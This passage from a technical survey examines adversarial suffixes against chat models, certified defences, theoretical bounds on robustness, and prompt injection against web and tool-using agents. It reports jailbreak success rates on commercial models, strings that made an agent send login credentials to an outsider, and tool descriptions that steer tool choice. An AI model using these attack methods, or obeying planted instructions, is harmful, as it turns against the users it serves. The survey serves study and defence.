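A suffix is universal if it works on many requests, and it transfers if it works on prompts or models it was not optimised for. Zou and colleagues showed both in 2023. One suffix fitted to 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also fitted suffixes to several open Vicuna and Guanaco models, then sent commercial models 388 requests with these suffixes attached.

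| Model | Request alone | One suffix, fitted to Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as broken if any suffix worked, so it overstates how well a single suffix transfers. The suffixes may also have worked on GPT-3.5 in part because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly a copy of the model under attack. Transfer to commercial models rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then began to fall, as the suffix became more specialised to the models used in the search.

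Transfer looked less reliable a year later. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found it inconsistent among 13 open models. Models whose safety training compared better and worse replies were extremely hard to break, even with suffixes fitted directly to them. Those trained only on example replies refused plain requests but were highly susceptible to suffixes.

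Tests on newer open models also give uneven results. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looked for suffixes that make a model answer in German, a harmless goal that doesn't involve refusals. A suffix fitted to 20 prompts on Qwen3-1.7B worked for 95% of those prompts on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60% on the larger Qwen3-4B. One fitted to Gemma-2-2B worked for 65% on an older model of the same size, but only 5% on Gemma-2-9B. These are small models from the same families, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of 2025 and 2026, and the 2023 rates are no guide to them either.

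Weak judges can inflate all such figures. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that they significantly overestimate transfer.

### What predicts transfer

Why does a suffix fitted to one request work on another? Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 pairs per model. They related success to three properties:

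- *Refusal connectivity* is the strength of the refusal signal for the request without a suffix.
- *Suffix push* is how far the suffix lowers that signal.
- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, and let the refusal direction lie along the first axis. If a suffix moves a request from (6, 8) to (1, 11), the refusal connectivity is 6, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

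The table gives the coefficients from their regressions, which account for some requests and suffixes succeeding more often than others. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when the property rises by one standard deviation. "Alone" means the regression used only that property, and "joint" means it used all three and their interactions. Asterisks mark coefficients that are not statistically significant.

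| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

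Suffix push is the only property with a large, consistent effect. A coefficient of 2.59 multiplies the odds by about 13, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 12%. Refusal connectivity on its own is significant only for Vicuna, and the effect of orthogonal shift changes sign between models in the joint regression, although the paper's abstract describes all three properties as strongly correlated with transfer.

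Refusal connectivity matters more in the joint regression because Ball and colleagues define push as the refusal signal before the suffix minus the signal after it. If a suffix pushes two requests by 5, one that started at 10 ends at 5, while one that started at 6 ends at 1. With push held fixed, a stronger initial signal therefore leaves a stronger final one. The coefficients suggest that transfer depends largely on how much refusal signal is left.

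This explanation is limited. Measuring push requires running the suffix with the new request on the model under attack, and by then the model is about to refuse or comply. The result shows how a suffix succeeds, but doesn't explain why a string fitted to one request should lower the signal for another.

When Ball and colleagues tried to use the properties to change outcomes, the effects were small. Rewording requests to alter their refusal signal changed success in the expected direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Searching for suffixes with more push raised the average success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best.

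Similarity between requests was also a weak predictor of success, explaining less than 5% of the variation even when measured with the model's own activations. A suffix can work on one request and fail on another that is close in meaning.

Attention capture predicts a suffix's universality moderately well. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma-2, Ben-Tov and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.55 between how strongly a suffix dominated attention in one middle-to-late layer and the share of requests on which it succeeded. The relationship held even when they measured dominance only on failed attacks, so it isn't just a by-product of success. But it accounts for only about 30% of the variation in how suffixes rank on universality.

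### Real features or accidental gaps

These results may mean that suffixes exploit features the model relies on. Ilyas and colleagues made this argument about images in 2019, proposing that different networks learn the same useful but fragile patterns. Alternatively, suffixes may be combinations of tokens so unlike ordinary text that training never shaped the model's response to them.

Research on machine-generated prompts gives some support to the features reading. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) describes unreadable strings that produce much the same behaviour as given natural prompts and also transfer between models. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examines such prompts on six models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output, some other tokens had no effect, and experts could pick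 out the influential ones afterwards. Even GCG suffixes sometimes contain readable fragments. Zou and colleagues found one that reads roughly as an instruction to restate the first sentence beginning with "Sure".

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) tested whether models can learn from unreadable text. It replaced the instructions in a small training set with unreadable equivalents and trained three models on each version. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 47% to 52% of direct comparisons with those trained on the originals. This supports the claim that unnatural languages are features only to the extent that the models learned from the instructions as well as from the answers.

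Gaps explain other findings better. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that machine-made prompts activate different units from human ones at every level of the network, and attributed this to unforeseen side effects of training. It also argued that the prompts don't work merely by accident, because different machine-made prompts activate some of the same units.

*FlipJev* (2026) shows how hard it can be to choose between the readings. It found suffixes that each worked across many documents and together reversed 43% of 264 yes-or-no decisions, while a neutral note reversed none. Most of the suffixes looked meaningful, resembling a question about whether the negative answer was accurate, but they did not work as instructions. Versions with different key words, or with the same key words in a different order, reversed at most 4% of decisions.

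The two readings predict different patterns of transfer. If suffixes exploit real features, they should work on independently trained models that have learned similar features, whereas if they hit gaps, they should work mainly on closely related models, such as fine-tuned copies. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that transfer increases with the similarity of two models' representations, as the features reading predicts. But it also found that training one model on another's harmless answers increased transfer, which also fits the gaps reading because this training makes the models more closely related.

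*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence of shared features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper listed the most active features for suffixes from different models and measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If the lists are equally long, two suffixes share about half their features, while a suffix and random text share about a sixth. The overlap was greater within model families, so ancestry also matters.

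This evidence best fits a mixed account. Refusal is a real feature that models use on ordinary requests, and suffixes from different models succeed by suppressing it. The way they suppress it, by capturing attention, looks more accidental. Readable jailbreaks capture attention much less strongly, and weakening the capture reduces ordinary performance only slightly, which would be surprising if models relied on that capture.

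If suffixes exploit gaps, a developer should be able to train a model to resist known suffixes with little loss of useful behaviour, though a new search may find other gaps. If they exploit features the model uses, new suffixes should keep working through the same features until training changes how the model uses them, which may also impair useful behaviour. Fine-tuning often leaves the model's representations in place. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a model's original representations to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version. Zhao and colleagues found that even training models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed their harmfulness signal.

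Such persistence fits both readings, since fine-tuning could preserve a gap as easily as a feature. The results for the Zephyr model trained against 20-token suffixes also fit both. Shorter suffixes still succeeded against it more often than 20-token ones, so the training may have closed gaps at only one length, or it may have hidden a feature that shorter suffixes still activate. Comparing the internal features that successful suffixes activate before and after such training would help distinguish the two readings.

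## What can be proved about stability in token space

A failed search does not prove that no working suffix exists, and testing random edits only estimates how common failures are. Establishing worst-case stability requires a certificate, a proof that no edit of a stated kind and size changes a system's output on a given input.

The most direct way to prove stability is to run the model on every edited version of the prompt. A prompt of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 50 × 31,999, or about 1.6 million, variants with exactly one token replaced. Testing them all takes as many model runs as six GCG searches. With exactly two tokens replaced, there are 1,225 pairs of positions and 31,999² ways to fill each pair. That gives about 1.25 trillion variants, and testing them would take as many model runs as nearly five million GCG searches. A practical certificate therefore needs an argument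 that covers all the edits without running the model on each one.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, put a separate safety filter in front of the chat model. The filter labels a prompt as harmful or safe. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs this filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it. Against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

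1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat with the last two tokens erased, then three, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version, and safe otherwise.

Suppose the filter flags a plain request, and an attacker adds a suffix of twenty tokens. With d = 20, one of the shortened versions is the plain request, so the procedure labels the attacked prompt harmful. At most 21 filter runs are enough to cover all 32,000²⁰ suffixes of that length.

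This proof holds even if the filter is unstable. One of the filters was DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained to classify prompts. When they ran GCG against that filter alone, 12 added tokens were enough to make it miss every harmful prompt.

Erase-and-check flags at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter flags when the prompts are clean. Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure certified accuracy using only clean prompts. It was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 with DistilBERT. These rates hold for every d, although a larger d requires more computation. DistilBERT missed none of its 120 prompts, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Its test prompts also came from the same collection as its training prompts, so it may miss more requests of other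 kinds.

Erase-and-check's guarantee against adversarial suffixes covers only harmful requests that its filter recognises without a suffix. When an attacker rewords a request, the guarantee applies only if the filter also recognises the new wording. The proof covers the filter's label and does not show that the chat model will refuse a prompt that gets past the filter.

Erase-and-check can also handle tokens inserted elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. The table gives this number for a 50-token prompt that may contain up to six inserted tokens.

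| Where the attacker may insert tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 286 |
| Scattered anywhere | 18.3 million |

Kumar and colleagues measured the running time on safe prompts averaging about 14 tokens. With DistilBERT on one graphics card, covering four scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds per prompt, and covering six took 28 seconds. Even this version doesn't certify stability under edit distance, because it covers only insertions, and erasing tokens can't restore a word of the request that the attacker has replaced.

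Erase-and-check has no matching certificate for safe prompts, and each extra version it checks gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. In the suffix tests, it passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and the published examples are plainly harmless, such as a question about supply and demand. If the filter flags "Explain how to build a bomb", erase-and-check must also flag "Explain how to build a bomb shelter". Some false alarms are unavoidable because the guarantee covers every suffix, including those that make a harmful prompt safe.

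Kumar and colleagues also considered a majority vote over the shortened versions, much like SmoothLLM's vote over randomly edited copies. They proved that such a vote can certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, or ten when d = 20. The limit is lower for requests that stop looking harmful after a few erasures. Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes because it labels a prompt harmful if even one version is flagged.

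A faster variant checks only a random sample of the shortened versions, so it provides no certificate. With a 30% sample, it detected over 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The sample includes the exact original request only 30% of the time, so the filter must also have flagged many versions that kept part of the suffix or lost part of the request. This fits the evidence that small random edits usually disable GCG suffixes.

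### Certificates under edit distance

A standard method for images draws a box around all the permitted inputs and calculates which outputs the inputs in the box can produce. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why this fails for text. If any character may change into any other, the box at each position must include the vectors of all characters, so the combined box contains every text of that length.

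Their own method, LipsLev, limits how much a single edit can change each layer's output. It applies to classifiers with a simple structure. The classifier looks up a vector for each character, combines the vectors of neighbouring characters with a convolutional layer, adds up the results and computes a score for each class. Let M_E be the largest change that one edit can cause in the looked-up vectors, M_K the most by which the convolutional layer can multiply a change, and M_W the same for the final scores. One edit can then change the margin between two classes by at most

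G = M_W · M_K · M_E,

so a margin of g survives any number of edits below g/G. Computing this takes one run of the classifier.

With ordinary training, G is too large to be useful. One classifier of film reviews had 89% accuracy and a G of about 2,850, and LipsLev certified none of its answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then divided each layer's output by that layer's constant throughout training, which keeps G at or below 1. Accuracy fell to 63%, compared with about 56% for always giving the same answer.

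The next table shows results on four tasks, each with the setting that certified the most answers at two edits. The certified columns give the share of texts whose answer is correct and provably survives every edit of the given size. "Exact" is the share that survived when the experimenters ran the classifier on every text one edit away.

| Task | Accuracy | Exact, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
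|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The exact and certified columns differ because the bound assumes that every layer reacts as strongly as it can. On news topics, LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the answers that were stable under one edit. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive test, which had to check up to 85,686 neighbours. At two edits, the exhaustive test ran out of time. The fake-news results look much better, but they come from only 50 articles.

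These certificates also cover edits that should change the label, such as the single-character change that turns "The film is now worth seeing" into "The film is not worth seeing".

LipsLev doesn't extend to transformers, the design behind current language models. Tokenizers merge characters into tokens, which makes it hard to bound how much a character edit changes the model's input, and transformers that read single characters instead of tokens perform poorly. Transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant for real-valued inputs, so multiplying the constants of their layers can't give a bound. A later overview, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), also describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional text classifiers.

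### How far an input can be from an error

Other proofs establish instability. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that for many input distributions, any classifier with a modest error rate has errors close to most inputs. The argument uses concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent parts to stay near its average.

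The simplest case is an input of n tokens drawn independently of one another. Let a be the probability that the classifier makes an error on such an input. Let D(x) be the smallest number of tokens that must change to turn x into an input on which the classifier errs, and let m be the average of D. The derivation has four steps:

1. Changing one token of x changes D(x) by at most 1.
2. For any function with this property, McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability of falling b or more below the average to exp(−2b²/n).
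3. Set b = m. D is m below its average only when D = 0, which means that x is itself an error. This has probability a, so a ≤ exp(−2m²/n).
4. Solving for m gives m ≤ √(n ln(1/a) / 2).

With an error rate of 1%, the average distance to an error is at most 48 token changes for n = 1,000 and at most 11 for n = 50. This limit grows with the square root of n, so it is a smaller share of a longer input, at 5% of the tokens for n = 1,000 and 21% for n = 50. The limit rises slowly as errors become rarer, reaching 83 and 19 changes when one input in a million is an error.

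Coin tosses show why this happens. Suppose a classifier errs whenever 1,000 fair tosses contain at least 537 heads, which has a probability of about 1%. Although errors are rare, most sequences have close to 500 heads, so changing about 37 tails to heads is usually enough to cause one.

In the theorem, an output is an error if it is wrong for the changed input, whose right answer may differ from that of the original. After 48 changes, a text may contain a different request. The theorem therefore doesn't show that worst-case stability fails, because worst-case stability concerns only edits that leave the correct behaviour the same.

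### Does the bound survive in real text?

The bound can fail completely when tokens are not independent, and tokens in real text are not. Suppose every text consists of one token repeated 1,000 times, the classifier errs only on texts that repeat one particular token, and 1% of texts do so. Every other text is 1,000 changes away from an error, so the average distance is 990 rather than 48. Ordinary text is much less rigid, but topic, style and language still link tokens that are far apart. If a model fails only on documents in some rare language, changing 48 tokens of an English document will not produce one of them.

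A weaker bound holds if only neighbouring tokens depend on each other, because the proof allows each independent part to be a block of tokens. If a text of 1,000 tokens consisted of 50 independent sentences of 20 tokens each, an attacker would have to change at most 11 sentences on average, or about 215 tokens. Sentences in a real document aren't independent either, so even this figure is optimistic for the attacker.

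Independence is sufficient for concentration but not necessary. Mahloujifar and colleagues list one space, random orderings of n items, where the same kind of result holds without independence. They leave open whether natural images are concentrated, and they do not discuss text.

The bound applies to random suffixes. If an experimenter fixes a request and draws twenty suffix tokens independently, the suffix meets the theorem's assumption exactly. A suffix counts as an error if it makes the model stop refusing. If one suffix in a million does so, a random suffix is on average at most 12 token changes from one that works. If fewer than about one in 10¹⁷ work, the bound exceeds 20, the length of the suffix, and is uninformative. Changing the suffix usually leaves the request the same, so the error is a real failure of stability.

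*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find a nearby error in time polynomial in n, provided that the parts of the input are independent and the error probability is not vanishingly small.

### Prompting a model into rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether a long enough prompt can bring out behaviour that a model rarely shows. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

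P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

in which P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The main theorem rests on two assumptions:

- After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- In text that P₋ produces, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a log ratio that averages more than β.

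Under these assumptions, some prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The prompt is text of the kind that P₋ would write. Each sentence of it is evidence that the text comes from P₋, so it shifts the model's predictions toward that component. Suppose P₋ starts with odds of one to a billion, and β is 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148. After four sentences they are about one to two, and after five they are 72 to one.

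Making the bad component rarer helps only a little, because the prompt length needed to elicit bad behavior depends on the logarithm of α. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/β sentences to that length. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well also adds to it, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of the behaviour, although Wolf and colleagues summarise it as covering any behaviour that meets that condition. If a model ignores its prompt and produces a rude sentence 1% of the time, no prompt can make it ruder. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no persistently rude component for a prompt to select. Non-zero probability is also a very weak condition, since language models normally give every token some probability.

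The main question is therefore whether real models contain such components. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract one from Llama 2 13B Chat, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences as the prompt. The original model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they estimated from the theory. For the behaviours and models they tested, they estimated β at 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) at 18 to 30. With ε = 0.1, these values give prompt lengths of one to seven sentences.

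The experiment supports the mechanism, but the fine-tuned copy may differ from anything inside the original model. The experiment also tests a different kind of change from a two-token edit. Several sentences in a hostile voice give the model a new context, and a human reader might also expect the text to continue differently after them.

### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

A result about transformers seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) studied functions that take n bits and return one of two answers. The sensitivity of such a function at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. The function's average sensitivity is the average of this number over all inputs.

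A function that returns the first of 1,001 bits has an average sensitivity of 1. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is even, has an average sensitivity of 1,001 because every flip changes the answer. Majority, which returns the more common bit, has an average sensitivity of about 25. All of it comes from the roughly 5% of inputs where the bits divide 501 to 500, and flipping any of the 501 matching bits changes the answer.

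Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer can compute a function like parity on long inputs only if its weights are set very precisely. Attention averages over many positions, so one flipped bit among n has a small effect, and the model has to amplify that effect greatly to change its answer. A slight random change to the weights disrupts the amplification. They measure this fragility as the average squared change in output after a tiny random change to the weights. For wide models and long inputs, it is at least about

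(average sensitivity) / 2n.

This stays well above zero for parity and shrinks toward zero for majority. Training by small steps is unlikely to reach such a precise setting, or to stay there.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. On inputs of 4 to 30 bits, fragility rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority and two other simple functions it stayed orders of magnitude lower. They also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, labelled by random functions. The models' answers on the remaining inputs made the whole function less sensitive than the original.

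The theorem applies in the limit of long inputs, to models that read in both directions and give a single answer, whereas chat models read from left to right and write long replies. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only functions of bits, with all inputs equally likely. The constraint largely disappears when a model writes out intermediate steps. Hahn and Rofin found little fragility, even at lengths of around 300, when the model computed parity one bit at a time. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes the same effect for models that reason in text before they answer.

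Some evidence goes beyond functions of bits. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that lower sensitivity went with better robustness. But low average sensitivity can't rule out adversarial inputs. If a function of n bits gives the wrong answer on a share a of inputs and the same right answer everywhere else, its average sensitivity is at most 2an, because a flip changes the answer only if it starts or ends at an input the function gets wrong. With n = 1,000 and one error in a million, that is at most 0.002, so a random flip almost never changes the answer. Yet by the concentration bound, an input is on average within 83 flips of an error. A preference for insensitive functions therefore favours average-case stability under single edits, but still allows failures that a search can reach in many steps.

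### Which models and texts the proofs cover

Erase-and-check works with any filter and any distribution of text, because it depends only on recovering the original prompt. The concentration bound also applies to every classifier, so a change in architecture or training method can avoid it only by reducing the error rate. But the bound requires a concentrated distribution of inputs, and whether human text is concentrated enough is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also applies to any architecture, but it depends on how the model's distribution over text divides into components.

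Only Hahn and Rofin's theorem is specifically about transformers, and it assumes uniformly random bits. None of these results proves that a transformer trained for chat will keep refusing a request no matter which two tokens are substituted, or that some pair of substitutions must end the refusal.

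## Agents that act on tool outputs and web pages

In an agent, software acts directly on a language model's replies, whereas a chat model's reply has no effect on the world until a person acts on it. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) studied a typical web agent in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*. Software converts the current page into a text outline called an accessibility tree and puts it in a prompt with the user's goal and a list of permitted actions. The language model replies with one of those actions, such as clicking on a numbered link. The software carries out the action in a browser, then repeats the process with the resulting page.

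A tool observation is text that an agent receives from a tool, file or web page and uses to choose its next action. Third parties write most of it. A seller, an advertiser or anyone who posts a comment can change part of the prompt without the user's knowledge. *LoginTrap* (2026) lists many ways for hostile content to reach a web agent, including visible text, page structure, pop-ups and advertisements. With an agent, an outsider adds the text and the user bears the consequences, whereas in the chat experiments the person who added the suffix also wanted the forbidden answer.

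The model's wording matters only if it changes the action. In the experiments by Johnson and colleagues, some replies used double quotation marks where the attacker's target had single ones, and the software still carried out the action the attacker wanted. An agent's actions can therefore be more stable than its words. But a small change in probability can also change which action the agent takes. If an agent gives approving a refund a probability of 0.51 and rejecting it 0.49, and the software takes the more probable action, moving 0.02 from approval to rejection reverses the decision.

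Each action an agent takes determines what it reads next. One wrong click takes it to a page it would not otherwise have seen, and all its later actions may differ even if it responds sensibly to every page. Comparing two whole runs can show that they diverged, but not how many decisions were unstable.

### How small errors add up

An agent's chance of making an error grows with the number of steps in a task, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of random edits tried. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a wrong action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one wrong action in 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate below about 1 in 50,000 per step.

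The 39% doesn't depend on what happens after the first error, as long as each step has a 0.1% chance of error when none has yet occurred. The figure would be lower if errors clustered on a few difficult tasks, just as repeated edits achieve less when only a few requests are vulnerable. If every run used the same hard-to-read website, testing on other sites would give the wrong error rate.

First errors also differ in how much harm they do. An agent can go back from a wrong link, but it may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists how errors compound over long runs among the open research questions. The calculation also assumes that errors are accidents, but an attacker who has found a string that works can put it on every page the agent is likely to visit.

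### Planted instructions and unstable actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest kettle on a shopping site. One seller adds a sentence to a listing that tells shopping assistants to ignore price and order this kettle, and the agent orders it. The added sentence changed what the page says, and the agent interpreted it correctly but treated it as a command instead of data. Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

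Now suppose the seller instead adds a meaningless string, or the site changes the label "price" to "cost", and the agent then orders a more expensive kettle. This is a failure of stability, because nothing on the page gives a reason for the new choice.

Under the definition of worst-case stability, both changes can count as failures, because the user still wants the cheapest kettle. But they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, training an agent never to follow instructions from a web page might not stop it from changing its choice when the page contains gibberish. An agent that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker worded it, would be responding consistently to meaning. High success rates for planted instructions are therefore poor evidence that small, meaningless edits change what agents do.

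A seller could also state a false price. An agent that believes the price may buy the wrong kettle, but so might a careful person. The mistake shows that the agent did not or could not check the claim. It is not evidence that the agent obeys planted commands or is unstable.

### Optimised strings in web pages

Johnson and colleagues used GCG to find meaningless strings that, when placed in a web page, made an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B take an action chosen in advance, such as clicking on a particular advertisement. The search could change only the string, not the user's instruction or the rest of the page.

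For each of five real websites, researchers fitted one string to 25 user instructions and tested it on 200. On every site, the agent took the attacker's chosen action for at least 83% of the test instructions. Strings were less effective on unfamiliar pages. One string fitted to eight login pages made the agent send both the username and the password to an outsider on seven of them. On eleven other login pages, the agent sent both on three and at least one on six.

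These are mostly failures of stability, and they affect actions rather than words. A few cases may be mixed, because some searches began with a string that already contained the target command. If the final string still contained the command, the agent may have been partly obeying it. A person would have to read each string to find out.

The strings were more likely to fail when the instruction had one obvious action, such as clicking on a named logo. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the model already gave the right action a very high probability in these cases, which made it harder for the string to change the model's choice. If so, agents may be least stable where several actions look reasonable, and an average attack success rate over easy steps would understate the risk at difficult ones.

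The strings did not transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B, so the evidence covers one small model whose weights the attacker had. It shows that worst-case stability can fail for actions, but not how many strings of the same length would work.

### Pictures on a shopping page

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) compared planted text with altered pictures on the same kind of task. The researchers wrote 200 attacks for simulated shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites. The attacker could change one item of their own by adding text or altering a picture by up to 16/256 per pixel value. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. Each attack had a specific goal, such as making the agent report a wrong colour or put the attacker's product in the basket.

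The table gives results for agents that used GPT-4o to choose actions. Some of these agents first captioned each picture, and the middle column gives the share of captions that carried the attacker's message.

| Attacker's change and how the agent received it | Captions with the attacker's message | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | No caption | 40% |
| Altered picture, caption from a separate open model | 92% | 31% |
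| Altered picture, caption from GPT-4o | 38% | 19% |
| Altered picture, no caption | No caption | 10% |

The 40% measures how often the agent obeyed planted instructions. The 10% is the cleanest measure of instability, since a person would see the same product in the altered picture and the agent received no text from the attacker. The two results with captions combine instability and obedience. A tiny change to the picture made the captioning model write a false statement or a command, and the agent then had to act on it. When the open model wrote the false captions, the agent did so in about a third of cases.

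Results for an older model help separate the two problems. With the same open captioning model, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when GPT-4V chose the actions and 31% of the time when GPT-4o did. The captioning model was equally easy to fool in both agents, so the difference must have arisen after it wrote the caption. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Rewording the text before GPT-4o read it lowered the success rate only from 31% to 27.5%, as one would expect if the caption's meaning misled the agent.

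GPT-4o's weights were secret, so for attacks without the open captioning model, Wu and colleagues optimised the pictures against other models and relied on transfer. A search with access to GPT-4o's weights might have succeeded more often, so the lower rates for these attacks don't prove that GPT-4o reads pictures more stably.

Adding a second model to evaluate the agent's actions and request another attempt reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received an accurate caption. When it received the same false caption as the agent, the success rate rose to 36%, because the evaluator accepted some harmful actions and rejected some good ones. An extra check can stop errors from accumulating, but in this test it helped only when the attacker could not alter the evaluator's input.

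### Descriptions that shift which tool an agent uses

Agents often choose between tools by reading short descriptions written by the tools' developers. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool and changed the description of one. They ran every case with the copies in both orders and recorded how often the model called each copy correctly. A model could call both, so the two rates can add up to more than its overall success rate.

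The largest effects came from claims about a tool and commands to use it. When the description of one copy ended by saying that the tool was the most effective and that the model should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that copy in 78.3% of cases and the plain copy in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. When the description said that a developer actively maintained the tool, GPT-4.1 used that copy in 79.7% of cases and the plain copy in 18.6%.

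The added sentences gave the model an untrue reason to prefer one tool, so none of this is evidence of instability. A person choosing between two unfamiliar products might also pick the one whose maker claims to maintain it.

Rewriting a description in a professional or casual tone, which is closer to a harmless edit, had almost no effect. Across ten models, the agents used the professional version correctly in 46.6% of cases and the original in 44.0%. The casual version did equally well. These figures give no sign that small changes of wording much influenced the choice, though an average near an even split could hide models that lean in opposite directions.

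The order of the tools mattered far more. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second at all. Order is meaningless here, so the choice is unstable in a literal sense, but either choice was right because the tools were identical. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first option would show the same preference without making a mistake. To show harmful instability, an experimenter would need one tool to be clearly better and find that reordering the tools makes the model choose the worse one.

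### Renamed actions, new formats and clutter

Most changes to tool observations are accidents, such as when a company renames a database field or a website starts writing dates differently. Four tests published in 2026 include such changes, and in the two with the clearest results, the conclusions differ by model.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on general research tasks and on customer-service tasks for an airline. When they changed the names of fields, the formats of dates and times, and the structure of tool replies, most models were about as accurate as on the original tasks. Accuracy varied more when the researchers reworded the user's instruction, sometimes with typos and abbreviations. Newer models generally handled this rewording only modestly better than older ones.

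The near-perfect scores for format changes are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. The score is

min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before, 1),

and it uses averages over all tasks. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks. If a change of format makes it fail 15 of those and succeed on 15 others, the score is a perfect 1, although the outcome changed on 30 tasks.

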